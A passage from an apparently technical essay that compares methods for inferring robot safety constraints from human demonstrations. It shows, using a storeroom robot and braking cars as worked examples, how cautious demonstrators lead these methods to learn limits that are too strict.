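Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, replaced the likelihood with a game. A policy player tries to earn as much reward as possible while respecting the current constraint. A constraint player then looks for a constraint that the policy breaks more than the expert does. The two take turns at

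$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E,\, r-\lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r-\lambda c)$$

where $J(\pi, f)$ is the total of $f$ that policy $\pi$ collects on average, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the constraint cost and $\lambda$ is the price of breaking the constraint.

Suppose the possible constraints in the storeroom all have the form "stay at least $k$ centimetres from the shelf", and the worker never came closer than 40. With no limit in force, the policy player passes at 6 centimetres. That policy violates any limit above 6, and the worker's behaviour satisfies any limit up to 40, so the constraint player might choose 20. The policy player moves out to 20 centimetres, the constraint player raises the limit to 30, and so on. The game ends at 40, where the robot no longer violates any limit that the worker satisfied. If 15 centimetres is actually safe,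 the robot has learned to stay 25 centimetres farther away than it needs to.

This is a success by the standard that Kim and colleagues set. They prove that, with enough rounds, the game yields a constraint under which the robot earns at least as much as the expert and breaks the true rule hardly more than the expert did. A robot that keeps 40 centimetres away meets both conditions. They argue that recovering the exact rule is a "red herring" in realistic problems, because two rules may differ only in places the expert never visits. That is reasonable while the robot does the expert's job, but less reassuring once somebody parks a trolley in the aisle, because matching the expert's reward on the old trips is then little evidence of what the robot can still do.

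Their experiments with a simulated four-legged walker recovered the rules. After ten rounds, the learned speed limit was within 0.006 of the true limit of 0.75, and the learned slope of a position limit matched the true slope to three decimal places. But the search covered only simple linear rules, and the experts were programs trained to maximize reward under the true rule. Such experts go right up to the limit, unlike a cautious person.

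Kim and colleagues also tested imperfect experts by adding random noise to every action. The learned limits were no longer exact, but the resulting policies were as safe as the noisy experts and earned more reward. This is good evidence that the method tolerates random errors. It doesn't show much about caution, because the noise averaged zero, whereas caution pushes actions consistently in one direction.

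### Ten tasks in one maze

An expert doing a single task leaves much of the world unvisited, and the game can end up forbidding those unvisited states. Engineers often make the policy player act partly at random so that it explores. It then visits every state it can reach, and the constraint player gains by forbidding each one that the expert did not visit. To address this, Kim and colleagues pool demonstrations of several tasks that share the same rules. The learner then searches for a single constraint that every expert respects.

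They tested this in a maze whose walls the walker could pass through at a cost. Laid out as a grid, the maze has 100 cells, of which 36 are wall and 64 are free. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal in the rightmost column, with starting points on the left. The researchers trained one constraint on a single task, tried two ways of combining ten constraints that they had trained separately, and trained one constraint on all the demonstrations together. A count of the grids they print gives the following errors:

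| Training | Free cells marked as wall (of 64) | Goals walled off (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 7 |
| Ten separate constraints, averaged | 16 | 6 |
| Ten separate constraints, a wall wherever any has one | 33 | 10 |
| One constraint from all ten tasks | 0 | 0 |

None of these grids marked a real wall as open, so every error made the boundary too tight. Averaging failed because most of the separately learned constraints had no demonstrations near a given goal. If demonstrations for one task enter a cell and those for nine others never do, the average still forbids the cell. Pooled training counts the visit as evidence that the cell is allowed, and doesn't count the other nine tasks as evidence against it.

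Pooling therefore corrects bans that come from missing data. It can correct excess margin only if some task gives people a reason to go closer. The maze did this because the route to several goals runs through passages one cell wide. The experts were also programs that planned from cell to cell, and a grid this coarse cannot show a margin smaller than a cell. If someone who keeps 40 centimetres from every shelf did ten storeroom tasks in a wide aisle, pooling those tasks would still give a margin of 40 centimetres.

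The theory has the same limitation. To identify a rule uniquely, Kim and colleagues need as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, or 400 for a 100-cell grid with four possible moves. The experts must be optimal, and each must be giving up reward because of the true rule. If cautious experts all stop before the true rule begins to bind, adding more of them will not meet the last condition. A second result needs fewer tasks and shows that the robot will roughly match the experts' safety and reward on average. It applies to new tasks drawn from the same source as the old ones, so it would not cover an aisle blocked for the first time.

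### Looking for the point where something holds a person back

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) reasoned that if a demonstrator is optimal, any path to the same goal that scores better on the demonstrator's objective must break a rule. Their method samples such paths and looks for sets of forbidden cells that include at least one cell from each path and none that the demonstrator used. A 25-cell grid has about 33.5 million possible sets. Four demonstrations reduce the number to 256, and the better-scoring paths reduce it to 3.

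That gain depends entirely on the demonstrator being optimal, and the researchers knew that people are not. When they used human steering in a driving simulator, they treated a path as certainly forbidden only if it cost less than 90 per cent of the human's. Paths between 90 and 100 per cent were given a probability of being forbidden, which fell as the cost rose. The human example still had the largest error of their experiments. A more cautious driver would exceed this 10 per cent allowance. If the best safe path costs 80 and a cautious driver's costs 100, the method marks the safe path as certainly forbidden. An allowance of 25 per cent would prevent this error, but the engineer would need to know in advance how cautious the driver was. Chou and colleagues warn that a large allowance may leave little to learn.

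*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) replaces sampling with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. Under this approach, if a person could lower the cost by moving a little further in some direction but doesn't, a limit must lie exactly where they stopped. Qiu and colleagues still used the KKT conditions in 2025.

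For the shelf, let $d$ be the distance at which the worker passes, and let each centimetre cost 1 unit. The unknown limit is $\theta$, so the worker must keep $d \ge \theta$. The conditions are

$$d \ge \theta, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\,(\theta - d) = 0, \qquad 1 - \lambda = 0$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how strongly the limit opposes moving closer. Moving closer would save 1 unit per centimetre, and the last condition requires the two to balance, so $\lambda = 1$. The third condition allows a nonzero $\lambda$ only where the path touches the limit, so the learned limit equals the worker's distance, $\theta = d$. If the true limit is 15 centimetres and the worker habitually adds 25, the learned limit is 40. It then forbids 25 centimetres of safe space, and ten more passes at the same distance would not change it.

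A more accurate cost function would change what the learner infers. Suppose the worker also dislikes being near the shelf, and at 40 centimetres the relief from moving one centimetre farther away exactly offsets the 1 unit of cost it adds. The two effects balance without a constraint, so $\lambda = 0$ and the pass gives no sign of a limit. The same applies to the unsteady worker who weighs the risk of a collision correctly and settles on 27 centimetres. That distance minimises a smooth cost function, but a learner that models only the cost of distance will infer a hard limit there.

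Chou and colleagues' method can learn part of the cost function together with the constraint, but how much it learns about the constraint depends on which motives the engineer allows for. In one test, the possible cost functions included some under which the demonstrator might have wanted the longest possible path, and the method could not mark any state as certainly safe or certainly unsafe. In another, the cost function had 20 unknown parameters instead of 2, but every version of it penalised length, and the method recovered the whole constraint. Allowing for a preference for wide margins would avoid false bans between 15 and 40 centimetres, but it would also weaken the evidence for a real ban there.

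The 2020 method collects every limit that fits the demonstrations, and calls a state certainly unsafe only if all of those limits forbid it. If the demonstrations are locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them, the true limit is among those collected, so any state that all of them forbid is guaranteed to be forbidden. A cautious worker's demonstrations are not locally optimal, so the guarantee does not apply. With a true limit of 15 centimetres and a pass at 40, the third condition requires $1 \times (15 - 40) = 0$, which is false, so the method discards the true limit. Chou and colleagues say that a guarantee is difficult for suboptimal demonstrations, although in practice their certain sets still tended to stay within the true ones.

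They tested a robot bartender with five human demonstrations, which they recorded in virtual reality. Some of the limits they wanted to learn were on how close the arm should come to a customer, who might find a sweeping movement aggressive, so the extra distance was part of the specification. But a 40-centimetre gap that the robot should keep next to a customer can waste space next to a shelf, and the KKT conditions would treat both gaps alike.

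These conditions also explain why demonstrations don't reveal a hazard that nobody is tempted to approach. A limit that the path never touches has $\lambda = 0$, so it drops out of the balance of forces. The worker's trips down the aisle therefore satisfy the equations equally well with or without a limit at the dock edge. Chou and colleagues' method can report that it is unsure about a state, which is better than declaring it safe, but the robot still has to act. If it plans only through states that are certainly safe, it may find no route. Chou and colleagues' fallback is to avoid only the states that are certainly unsafe, which would allow the robot to plan a path through the dock edge.

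### Allowing only mixtures of what people did

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) infer constraints without using the demonstrators' motives or rewards. Their method assumes that every demonstration is safe and allows only behaviour that amounts to a mixture of the demonstrations.

If two demonstrated policies have average constraint costs $J_1$ and $J_2$, both within the limit $\epsilon$, then a robot that follows the first with probability $w$ and the second otherwise has a cost of

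$$w J_1 + (1-w) J_2 \le \epsilon$$

The mixture is therefore safe too. The method describes each policy by its averages on certain features, such as speed or time spent near other cars, and treats these averages as the coordinates of a point. The permitted region is the convex hull of the demonstrated points, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them. Lindner and colleagues prove that this is the largest region anyone can guarantee is safe without further assumptions, because for any policy outside it, some set of constraints would fit every demonstration and still forbid that policy.

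For a worker who passes at between 40 and 90 centimetres, the hull stops at 40. The method is too tight by design. It excludes closer passes because the worker never demonstrated them, not because it infers a rule against them. It also handles the dock edge better than the other methods, because a trip over the edge lies outside the hull and so remains forbidden. Both results depend on the features. If the only feature were average distance from the shelf, a robot that alternated between 5 and 115 centimetres would average 60 and count as a permissible mixture of the demonstrations. The features would have to record how much time the robot spends at each distance and whether it has crossed the edge.

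Adding demonstrations enlarges the hull, and Lindner and colleagues prove that the method eventually loses no achievable reward. The proof assumes that the demonstrators have varied goals and either act optimally or have at least some chance of showing each extreme of the safe region. A consistently cautious worker has no chance of showing them all. In a simulated road junction, the method needed about 200 synthetic demonstrations to earn high rewards. When it found no workable policy inside the hull, the car stood still before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward.

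Kim and colleagues object that such a learner merely replays expert behaviour and may do very badly on a new task. This is partly fair, but only the learner's feature averages have to be mixtures of the demonstrated ones, so it can still behave in ways the experts never showed. In one of Lindner and colleagues' tests, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns, and the car used the resulting constraints to drive straight on, safely and with good rewards. The objection is stronger when every expert kept a wide safety margin, because no mixture of wide margins produces a narrow one.

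### Better-paying paths that nobody took

Zhang and colleagues combine KKT conditions with invented paths in a method called Counterfactual KKT. The method first learns from the demonstrations how the machine moves. It then takes 24-step stretches of the demonstrations, randomly alters the actions to make 64 variants of each, and predicts each variant's reward. If that reward is higher than the expert's, the method treats the variant as evidence of a prohibition. A neural network learns to mark these variants as forbidden and the expert's own states as permitted, without any machine having to break a rule to provide the examples.

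The supporting proof argues by contradiction that any path with a higher reward than the expert's must break a rule, because an optimal expert would have taken it if it were permitted. In five simulated tasks, between 92 and 100 per cent of the variants that the method kept did break the hidden rule at some point. But the experts came from a standard benchmark, and the test did not include deliberate caution. A variant of the shelf worker's path that passes at 30 centimetres saves space and harms nothing. Its reward is higher than the worker's, so the method would add it to the forbidden examples.

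Zhang and colleagues also trained each half of the method alone. They then checked what share of a mixed set of movements, some safe and some not, each learned rule would permit:

| Simulated machine and hidden limit | Truly permitted | Invented paths only | KKT conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speed | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
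| Cheetah, position | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, speed | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

With only invented paths, the learner ranked safe and unsafe states fairly well but rejected every movement, because it had no information about where prohibition should end. With only the KKT conditions, it usually permitted too much, since the expert's states give little information about places the expert never went. Combining the two was closer to the truth on average, but still permitted less than the true share on all five machines, even though the experts were not cautious people. Robots trained with the combination still broke the hidden rules in between 3 and 74 of every 1,000 steps, so the learned boundaries were too strict overall but still too loose in places.

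The method works best where approaching the limit brings extra reward, as when a walker is rewarded for speed and the hidden rule caps how fast it may go. It invents paths by making changes near the demonstrations and keeping those that increase the reward. It would invent no path across a dock edge far from every demonstrated trip, with no extra reward beyond it.

### One squeeze past the trolley

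Suppose the storeroom worker has kept at least 40 centimetres from the shelf all week, although the reward favours passing closer. If each method can distinguish small differences in distance, all five put the limit at about 40. Then somebody parks the trolley, and the worker steers the robot through the gap once, 30 centimetres from the shelf. The methods' rules imply the following changes:

| Method | Limit after the squeeze | Dock edge |
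|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 30 cm | Open, since the model expects few trips there |
| Constraint game with pooled tasks | 30 cm | Open, unless the policy explores at random |
| KKT conditions | 30 cm | Undecided |
| Mixtures of demonstrations | 30 cm | Closed, if a feature registers it |
| Counterfactual KKT | Depends on the settings | Undecided |

The first four methods move the limit to 30 centimetres because they cannot forbid anything a demonstrator did, so one close pass overrides a week of wide ones. Under the KKT conditions, no single limit now explains both distances exactly. The version for imperfect demonstrators keeps the limit at the closest pass and fits the wide passes poorly. Counterfactual KKT has contradictory examples, because the squeeze marks 30 centimetres as permitted while variants of the earlier trips mark it as forbidden. The result depends on how heavily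 the engineer weights each kind of example. Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation that these weights must be set separately for each environment.

The improvement stops at 30 centimetres, although 15 would be safe, because the gap never forced the worker any closer. An engineer could set up tighter gaps on purpose, much as active methods choose their next demonstration, but the worker has to be willing to drive through them. If the worker stops behind the trolley and waits for someone to move it, the recordings will contain another example of a person who gave up reward to stay 40 centimetres from the shelf.

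## Why one demonstrator's limits misfit another machine

The best distance from the shelf depends on how steadily the worker steers, but once the robot drives itself, it depends on the robot. The rule for the best margin, $\varphi(m/\sigma) = \sigma/C$, gives the size of the change. With the earlier values, a collision cost $C$ of 1,000 and a movement error $\sigma$ of 10 centimetres, a person should keep 27 centimetres away. Suppose a steadier machine and a less steady one both copy that distance:

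| Who steers | Error | Best margin | Average cost per pass at the best margin | Average cost per pass at 27 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 10 cm | 27 cm | 30 | 30 |
| Steadier machine | 1 cm | 3.5 cm | 4 | 27 |
| Less steady machine | 20 cm | 49 cm | 56 | 115 |

The copied margin is wider than the steadier machine needs, so that machine loses more than 23 centimetres of usable space on every pass. The less steady machine needs a wider margin than the copied one, and it hits the shelf about once in 11 passes. The margin was exactly right for the person who demonstrated it, so removing all excess caution from the recordings would not fix either error.

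### The point of no return

Machines also differ in how quickly they can stop. A car braking at a rate $a$ from speed $v$ travels $v^2/2a$ before it stops. At 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), that is 50 metres for a car that brakes at 4 m/s² and 25 metres for one that brakes at 8 m/s².

Suppose a wall blocks the road with no room to steer around it. The failure set contains only contact with the wall, but at 20 metres a second, the car with weak brakes can no longer stop in time if it is 30 metres away. The *backward reachable tube* is the set of all states from which a system can no longer avoid failure, given how it moves. At this speed, it extends 50 metres from the wall for the car with weak brakes and 25 metres for the car with strong ones. At 5 metres a second, those distances fall to about 3 metres and 1.6 metres.

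Stopping distance also depends on how quickly the driver reacts. Someone who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 30 metres before touching the brake. The car with strong brakes therefore needs 55 metres to stop with that driver, but 29 metres with a computer that reacts in 0.2 seconds.

### Why demonstrations point to the tube

Qadri and colleagues proved that constraint inference recovers the tube rather than the failure set, provided the solver is perfect and the expert visits every state it safely can. An expert who never hits the wall never enters the tube, because every path from inside the tube ends at the wall. Staying out of the tube also means staying off the wall, because the tube contains the failure set. A rule against touching the wall and a rule against entering the tube therefore permit the same behaviour, so no recording of safe driving can show which one the expert was following.

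The rest of the proof explains why the learner ends up with the larger set. It follows one round of the constraint game, in which the policy starts with no constraint and acts partly at random, so it visits every state with some probability. A classifier then learns to tell the policy's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state $s$ the score

$$\hat{c}(s) = \ln\frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}$$

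where $\rho_L(s)$ is how often the learner's policy visits the state and $\rho_E(s)$ is how often the expert does. If the learner visits a state twice as often as the expert, the score is 0.7. If it visits a thousand times as often, the score is 6.9. Where the expert never goes, the denominator is zero and the score is infinite, and these states make up the learned prohibition. An expert who goes everywhere outside the tube leaves only the tube with infinite scores.

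### What a cautious expert adds

Few people go everywhere they safely can. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that such coverage is hard to guarantee, although pooling several tasks helps. If the expert avoids a safe region out of caution, $\rho_E$ is zero there too, and the score is again infinite. The learned set is then the tube plus everything the expert avoided. Qadri and colleagues do not report this as a finding, but it follows directly from their proof.

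Suppose a driver never brakes harder than 4 m/s² in a car that can manage 8. At 20 metres a second, this driver always stays at least 50 metres from the wall ahead, so the learner forbids going any closer at that speed. The car needs only 25 of those metres to stop, and the other 25 come from the driver's caution. The recordings would look the same if a bolder driver had braked as hard as possible in a car that could manage only 4 m/s².

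Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, draw a similar conclusion about their own method. The method compares the expert with a controller that heads for the goal and changes course only for safety. If the expert also changes course for other reasons, the method marks some of the safe states that the expert skipped as forbidden. In one of their tests, the demonstrations passed close to a round obstacle in the middle of an open area. The learner marked the obstacle as unsafe, but also the empty space far from it, where no demonstration had gone.

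Real learners cannot produce infinite scores, which blurs the difference between "never" and "rarely". In their experiments, Qadri and colleagues limited scores to between −1 and 1 and treated anything above 0.6 as probably unsafe. With a cut-off like this, a learner may forbid a place that the expert entered only a few times.

### Two simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on two simulated cars that had to get past a round obstacle. Both cars move forward at 0.6 units of speed by default. The agile car can turn faster and can add or subtract up to 1.5 units of speed, while the sluggish car can add or subtract only 0.7. A disturbance such as wind can push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis. When facing the obstacle, the agile car can back away at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest possible push of 0.85. The sluggish car can back away at only 0.1, so the wind can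 carry it into the obstacle from some distance away.

The researchers calculated both tubes numerically, then ran constraint inference on about 200 demonstrations for each car, with varied starting points and goals. The learned set was larger for the sluggish car, as the theory predicts, and both sets resembled the calculated tubes. They attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations. The evidence for the match is mainly visual, because the accuracy scores, according to their caption, measure agreement with the obstacle itself rather than with the tube. The experts were programs, so the experiment does not show how much human caution would add.

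Most earlier studies used agile machines, which can stop or swerve almost instantly. For such machines, the learned set and the failure set are nearly the same, and Qadri and colleagues think this is why researchers mistook the first for the second.

Yang and Sibai's results suggest that safe limits are harder to learn for a machine that needs time to recover from danger. They trained safety filters, which change a machine's intended action as little as possible to keep it safe, on learned limits and compared them with filters trained on correct safety labels. For a simulated robot that can stop at once, neither filter allowed a collision, and the robot reached its goal in 81 per cent of runs with the learned limits and 86 per cent with the correct labels. For a drone that had to right itself before hitting the ground, the collision rate was 17.1 per cent with the learned limits and 1.5 per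 cent with the correct labels. A shortcut in training caused part of that difference, and without it the rate with the learned limits was 9.3 per cent. The learned boundary was therefore too loose in places, even though the method tends to forbid too much.

### Moving a limit from one machine to another

If an engineer gives the car with strong brakes a limit learned from the car with weak ones, the car with strong brakes must start slowing 50 metres from the wall when 25 would be enough. There may even be no plan that satisfies the limit. If the car turns onto the road at 20 metres a second with the wall 40 metres ahead, it could stop with 15 metres to spare, but it is already inside the forbidden region. Qadri and colleagues mention this possibility as a further problem with careless transfer.

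In the other direction, the result depends on how the car uses the limit. If the car with weak brakes waits until the 25-metre limit to brake, it hits the wall at about 14 metres a second. But if it plans ahead with an accurate model of its own brakes, it stops in time. The learned set covers every speed, so the car needs a path that stays outside the set until it stops, and every such path starts braking at least 50 metres from the wall. The planner therefore adds the missing 25 metres, and the car loses nothing by using the other car's limit.

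Qadri and colleagues make this argument for limits learned from a machine so agile that its tube equals the failure set. They also conclude that limits learned from a moderately agile machine would make a less agile one too cautious, but this conflicts with the first step of their proof. The less agile machine is permitted the same behaviour whether the ban covers the failure set or its own tube. They assume that the moderately agile machine's tube lies between those two sets, so banning that tube must permit the same behaviour too. A learned limit is too tight only when it comes from a machine less agile than the one using it. They did not test any of these transfers.

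Other researchers have transferred learned limits between machines, though the machines usually differed too little to reveal much about stopping distances. Anwar and colleagues learned a limit from a simulated four-legged walker and gave it to a simple point robot and to a copy of the walker with two disabled legs. The true rule was a fixed line on the ground, the same for every machine. Both robots reached the level of an expert. With limits from two other methods, the robots broke no rules but earned less reward than robots trained without any limit, which suggests that those limits were far too tight.

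Lindner and colleagues compared their method with plain imitation in small grid worlds. Both methods did equally well in the original setting and on a new task. When the researchers changed how the environment responded to actions, imitation became unsafe, but their method stayed safe. This makes sense if the same action now leads somewhere else, because a robot that knows which places the limits apply to can choose a different action to stay within them.

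Similar machines may need little correction. *FeasibleCap* (2026) describes a system that guides people to demonstrate only movements that a chosen robot arm can perform. A real arm succeeded in 8 of 10 replays when the demonstrations had followed its own limits and in 7 of 10 when they had followed another arm's. But both arms had seven joints, and the test measured whether the arm could repeat a movement, not how much room it kept. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) gives an upper bound on how much performance a learner can lose when it infers a reward from an expert whose dynamics differ from its own. The bound grows with that difference, but it doesn't show whether the learner will be too cautious or too bold.

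### Separating the hazard from the machine

If a learner recovered the wall's position, any machine could use it to work out its own stopping distance. One way to get closer to this is to leave speed out of the description. Cars doing 20 metres a second never come within 25 metres of the wall, but a driver who parks there may creep up to half a metre from it. A learner that records only positions would include those parked cars in its data, so it would set its limit closer to the wall. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning from features that do not depend on the dynamics, and Anwar and colleagues used only position for the point robot. If the driver always parked 3 metres away, the learned limit would still be 3 metres too far from the wall.

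Chou and colleagues separate the two by having the engineer supply the dynamics. Their 2018 method considers only paths that the machine could physically follow, and it needs only one forbidden cell on each better-scoring path. A path that runs into the wall at speed goes through the tube first, but forbidding the wall is enough to rule that path out. The method leaves the cells in between undecided and does not automatically forbid them.

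Zhang and colleagues learn the dynamics from the demonstrations instead. Their equations contain a separate term for how the machine moves, so they can attribute an early turn to the machine's poor handling rather than to a bigger obstacle. When they supplied the shape and centre of a round obstacle, a single demonstration was enough to recover its radius correctly for a simulated quadcopter (8) and closely for a simulated swimmer (0.22 instead of 0.20).

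Their version for hazards of unknown shape separates the two less cleanly. Training raises the average danger score over all 24 steps of each higher-reward path, but the proof implies only that at least one step breaks the rule, so the learner can also come to forbid harmless states along the path. Zhang and colleagues chose the average because it trains faster and because such paths usually break the rule at several steps.

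As another approach for future work, Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and forbidding only what every learned limit forbids. For the two cars, the combined limit would be 25 metres. Adding more machines could reduce that distance, but it would approach zero only if one of them could stop almost instantly. The same procedure would remove the extra distance a gentle driver leaves if someone else braked later in the same car. However, if one learned limit wrongly allowed part of a hazard, the combined limit would allow it too.

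### Working backwards from a safety filter

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, recover the obstacle itself by watching a robot whose safety filter they know. Two robots carry furniture together, and only one of them knows where an obstacle is. That robot's filter picks the action closest to the intended one that satisfies

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s_t), \qquad h(s) = d(s)^2 - r^2$$

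where $d(s)$ is the distance from the obstacle's centre, $r$ is the radius to keep clear, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the robot may use up its remaining room. The condition slows the robot down before it reaches the limit, and this early reaction gives its partner something to learn from.

A partner can infer where the obstacle lies from the direction in which the filter changes the intended action, then use the condition to calculate the distance. Suppose $r$ is 1 metre, $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the robot is heading straight for an obstacle whose centre is 2 metres away. Then $h$ is 3 and may fall only to 2.4, so the robot can move 16 centimetres closer in the next step. A partner that sees the filter shorten the step to 16 centimetres can solve the same equation for the distance to the centre and get 2 metres. Nguyen and colleagues prove that for round obstacles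 the answer is unique, provided that the filter is changing the action and the robot can move freely enough.

In 100 simulated runs with two or three obstacles each, their method found 90 per cent of the obstacles, with an average position error of 0.001. When the filter reacted only at the limit, the same inference found 19 per cent, mainly because the robot that knew about the obstacle often turned away only after its partner had hit it. The method also worked on two real four-legged robots joined by a rope, which walked around an obstacle and through a gap between two walls.

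To protect its partner, the robot that knows about an obstacle has to keep extra room, equal to the greatest distance allowed between the two robots. This extra room does no harm, because the design fixes its size and the partner can allow for it. A person's extra room is harder to deal with because nobody knows its size. Suppose the robot in the example keeps 1.4 metres clear while its partner still assumes 1 metre. The next step is about 10 centimetres, and the partner places the obstacle's centre 1.63 metres away. That is 37 centimetres too close, so nearly all of the 40 centimetres of hidden caution ends up as error in the obstacle's estimated position.

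An engineer usually doesn't know what action a human demonstrator intended either. Recordings of the storeroom worker show where the robot went, but not where the worker would have steered it if the shelf hadn't been there.

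## How risk aversion and habit are mistaken for rules

Even if a learner correctly predicted where the worker would have steered without the shelf, it would still have to infer why the worker stayed away. A ramp near the loading dock is a simpler example of this problem. Crossing it saves 20 units on each trip, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the robot tips over, which loses 1,000 units. On average, crossing gains 20 units and loses 10, so a worker who cared only about averages would cross every time, but this worker always goes round.

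At least three explanations fit. The warehouse may have a rule against using the ramp. The harm from tipping over may be larger than the engineer thinks, and if it exceeds 2,000, the detour is the better choice. Or the harm may be exactly 1,000 and the worker may dislike the risk. In the first case the robot should stay off the ramp, in the second it should raise its estimate of the harm, and in the third it should probably cross. Collecting ratings instead of recordings leaves the same ambiguity, because a cautious annotator can prefer a refusal for any of these reasons.

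### What distorted odds do to the inferred harm

One way to dislike a risk is to give its probability too much weight. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted a curve to people's choices between gambles with stated odds. For losses, the curve is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.69$$

where $w(p)$ is the weight that a loss of probability $p$ carries in the decision. A 1 per cent risk counts as about 4 per cent, and a 90 per cent risk as about 77 per cent. The two errors meet at a probability of about 38 per cent, where the weight is correct.

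Suppose the worker follows this curve and the true harm is $H$. The smallest saving that would tempt the worker onto the ramp is $w(p)H$. A learner that assumes undistorted probabilities takes that saving to be $p\hat{H}$, so its estimate of the harm is $\hat{H} = H\,w(p)/p$. With a true harm of 1,000, the estimates are:

| Chance of tipping over | Weight the worker gives it | Smallest saving the worker accepts | Harm the learner infers |
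|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8 | 8,400 |
| 1% | 4% | 40 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 17% | 170 | 1,700 |
| 90% | 77% | 775 | 860 |

The learner infers a harm about four times too large from choices about 1 per cent risks, so the robot does not cross for any saving between 10 and 40 units, although crossing would be worth it on average. The learner infers a harm about 14 per cent too small from choices about 90 per cent risks, so the robot would cross for some savings that are not worth it. One worker can therefore teach a boundary that is much too strict for rare accidents and slightly too loose for likely ones. Competent people rarely demonstrate 90 per cent risks, so most recordings would push the learner towards being too strict.

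That prediction depends on the curve, which describes people who have been told the odds. A worker who learns the odds from experience, like the drivers who follow too closely, may give a rare risk almost no weight.

### Why watching for longer does not settle it

The engineer can tell the three explanations apart by changing the risk and the saving, but not by watching a thousand more trips under the same conditions, because all three predict a detour every time. If the engineer cuts the risk of tipping to 0.1 per cent, a worker obeying a rule still goes round, but a worker who believes tipping over does 4,000 units of harm crosses, and so does one who overweights small risks. If the risk is 10 per cent and the saving is 250 units, the worker who overweights small risks crosses, because the risk feels like a loss of 170 units, which is less than the saving. The worker who believes in a harm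 of 4,000 expects to lose 400 and goes round.

But this test works only because the engineer has spelled out each explanation in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied a learner that had no such explanations to start from. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including every bias and lapse. If $R$ is the reward the person cares about and $p$ is the planner, the behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$. The learner has to work out both $R$ and $p$ from $\pi$ alone. They assume the learner already knows the environment and what the person would do in every state, so it has nothing left to observe.

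Even then, every possible reward fits the behaviour, because any reward can be paired with a planner that produces $\pi$ regardless of the reward. A robot that acts on such an inference has no useful guarantee. Whatever it does, its shortfall under some candidate reward would be at least half that of the worst possible robot.

The usual response to this kind of result is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they show that some absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible. The worker might want nothing at all and act out of pure habit, or might value every movement they make for its own sake, including going round the ramp. Each explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Simplicity doesn't even distinguish a worker who fears tipping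 over from one who longs to tip over but always plans for the opposite of what they want, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of human motives is longer than the absurd ones. Their reasons are that such an account would need a lot of detail and that people often disagree about what is rational. The argument is persuasive, but it concerns a learner that starts with almost no assumptions. The engineer in the storeroom knows that nobody wants a robot to tip over, which excludes most of the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions, and conclude that a learner needs some of them and cannot get them from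 observation. For the ramp, the engineer needs an assumption about how people treat risk.

### How wrong the model of the person can be

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, usually assumes that people act optimally or with some random error. Both assumptions are false, so it matters how inaccurate they can be before the inferred goals are wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) answered this question exactly for three common models of behaviour, given finitely many states and actions and unlimited data.

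A learner that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error in that assumption. The Boltzmann model, which Armstrong and Mindermann call noisy rationality, assumes people are exponentially more likely to take better actions. A learner that uses it still infers a reward with the right optimal behaviour if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the learner must also rank all other behaviours correctly, it can be wrong only about how random the person's choices are. The third model assumes people maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, and a learner that uses it still gets the ranking right only if its sole error is in the size of that bonus.

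Crossing the ramp is the better action, so a scatterbrained worker who crosses on six trips out of ten satisfies the condition for the Boltzmann model there, because the worker chooses the better action more often than not. A cautious worker who crosses on only one trip in ten fails the condition, however consistent that worker is. The guarantee therefore covers random mistakes of almost any size, but not a habit of preferring the safer action.

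Overweighting a risk also resembles a false belief about how the world works. On the ramp, where only one bad outcome is possible, a worker who gives a 1 per cent risk a weight of 4 per cent acts exactly like one who believes the robot tips over on 4 trips in 100. Skalse and Abate proved that common models of behaviour guarantee the right optimal behaviour only if the learner is exactly right about both how the person thinks actions lead to outcomes and how heavily the person discounts the future.

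A year later, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measured how large the resulting error can be. It used a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rewards rank all behaviours identically. If the learner's odds or discount rate differ even slightly from the person's, nobody can guarantee an error below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate call very large.

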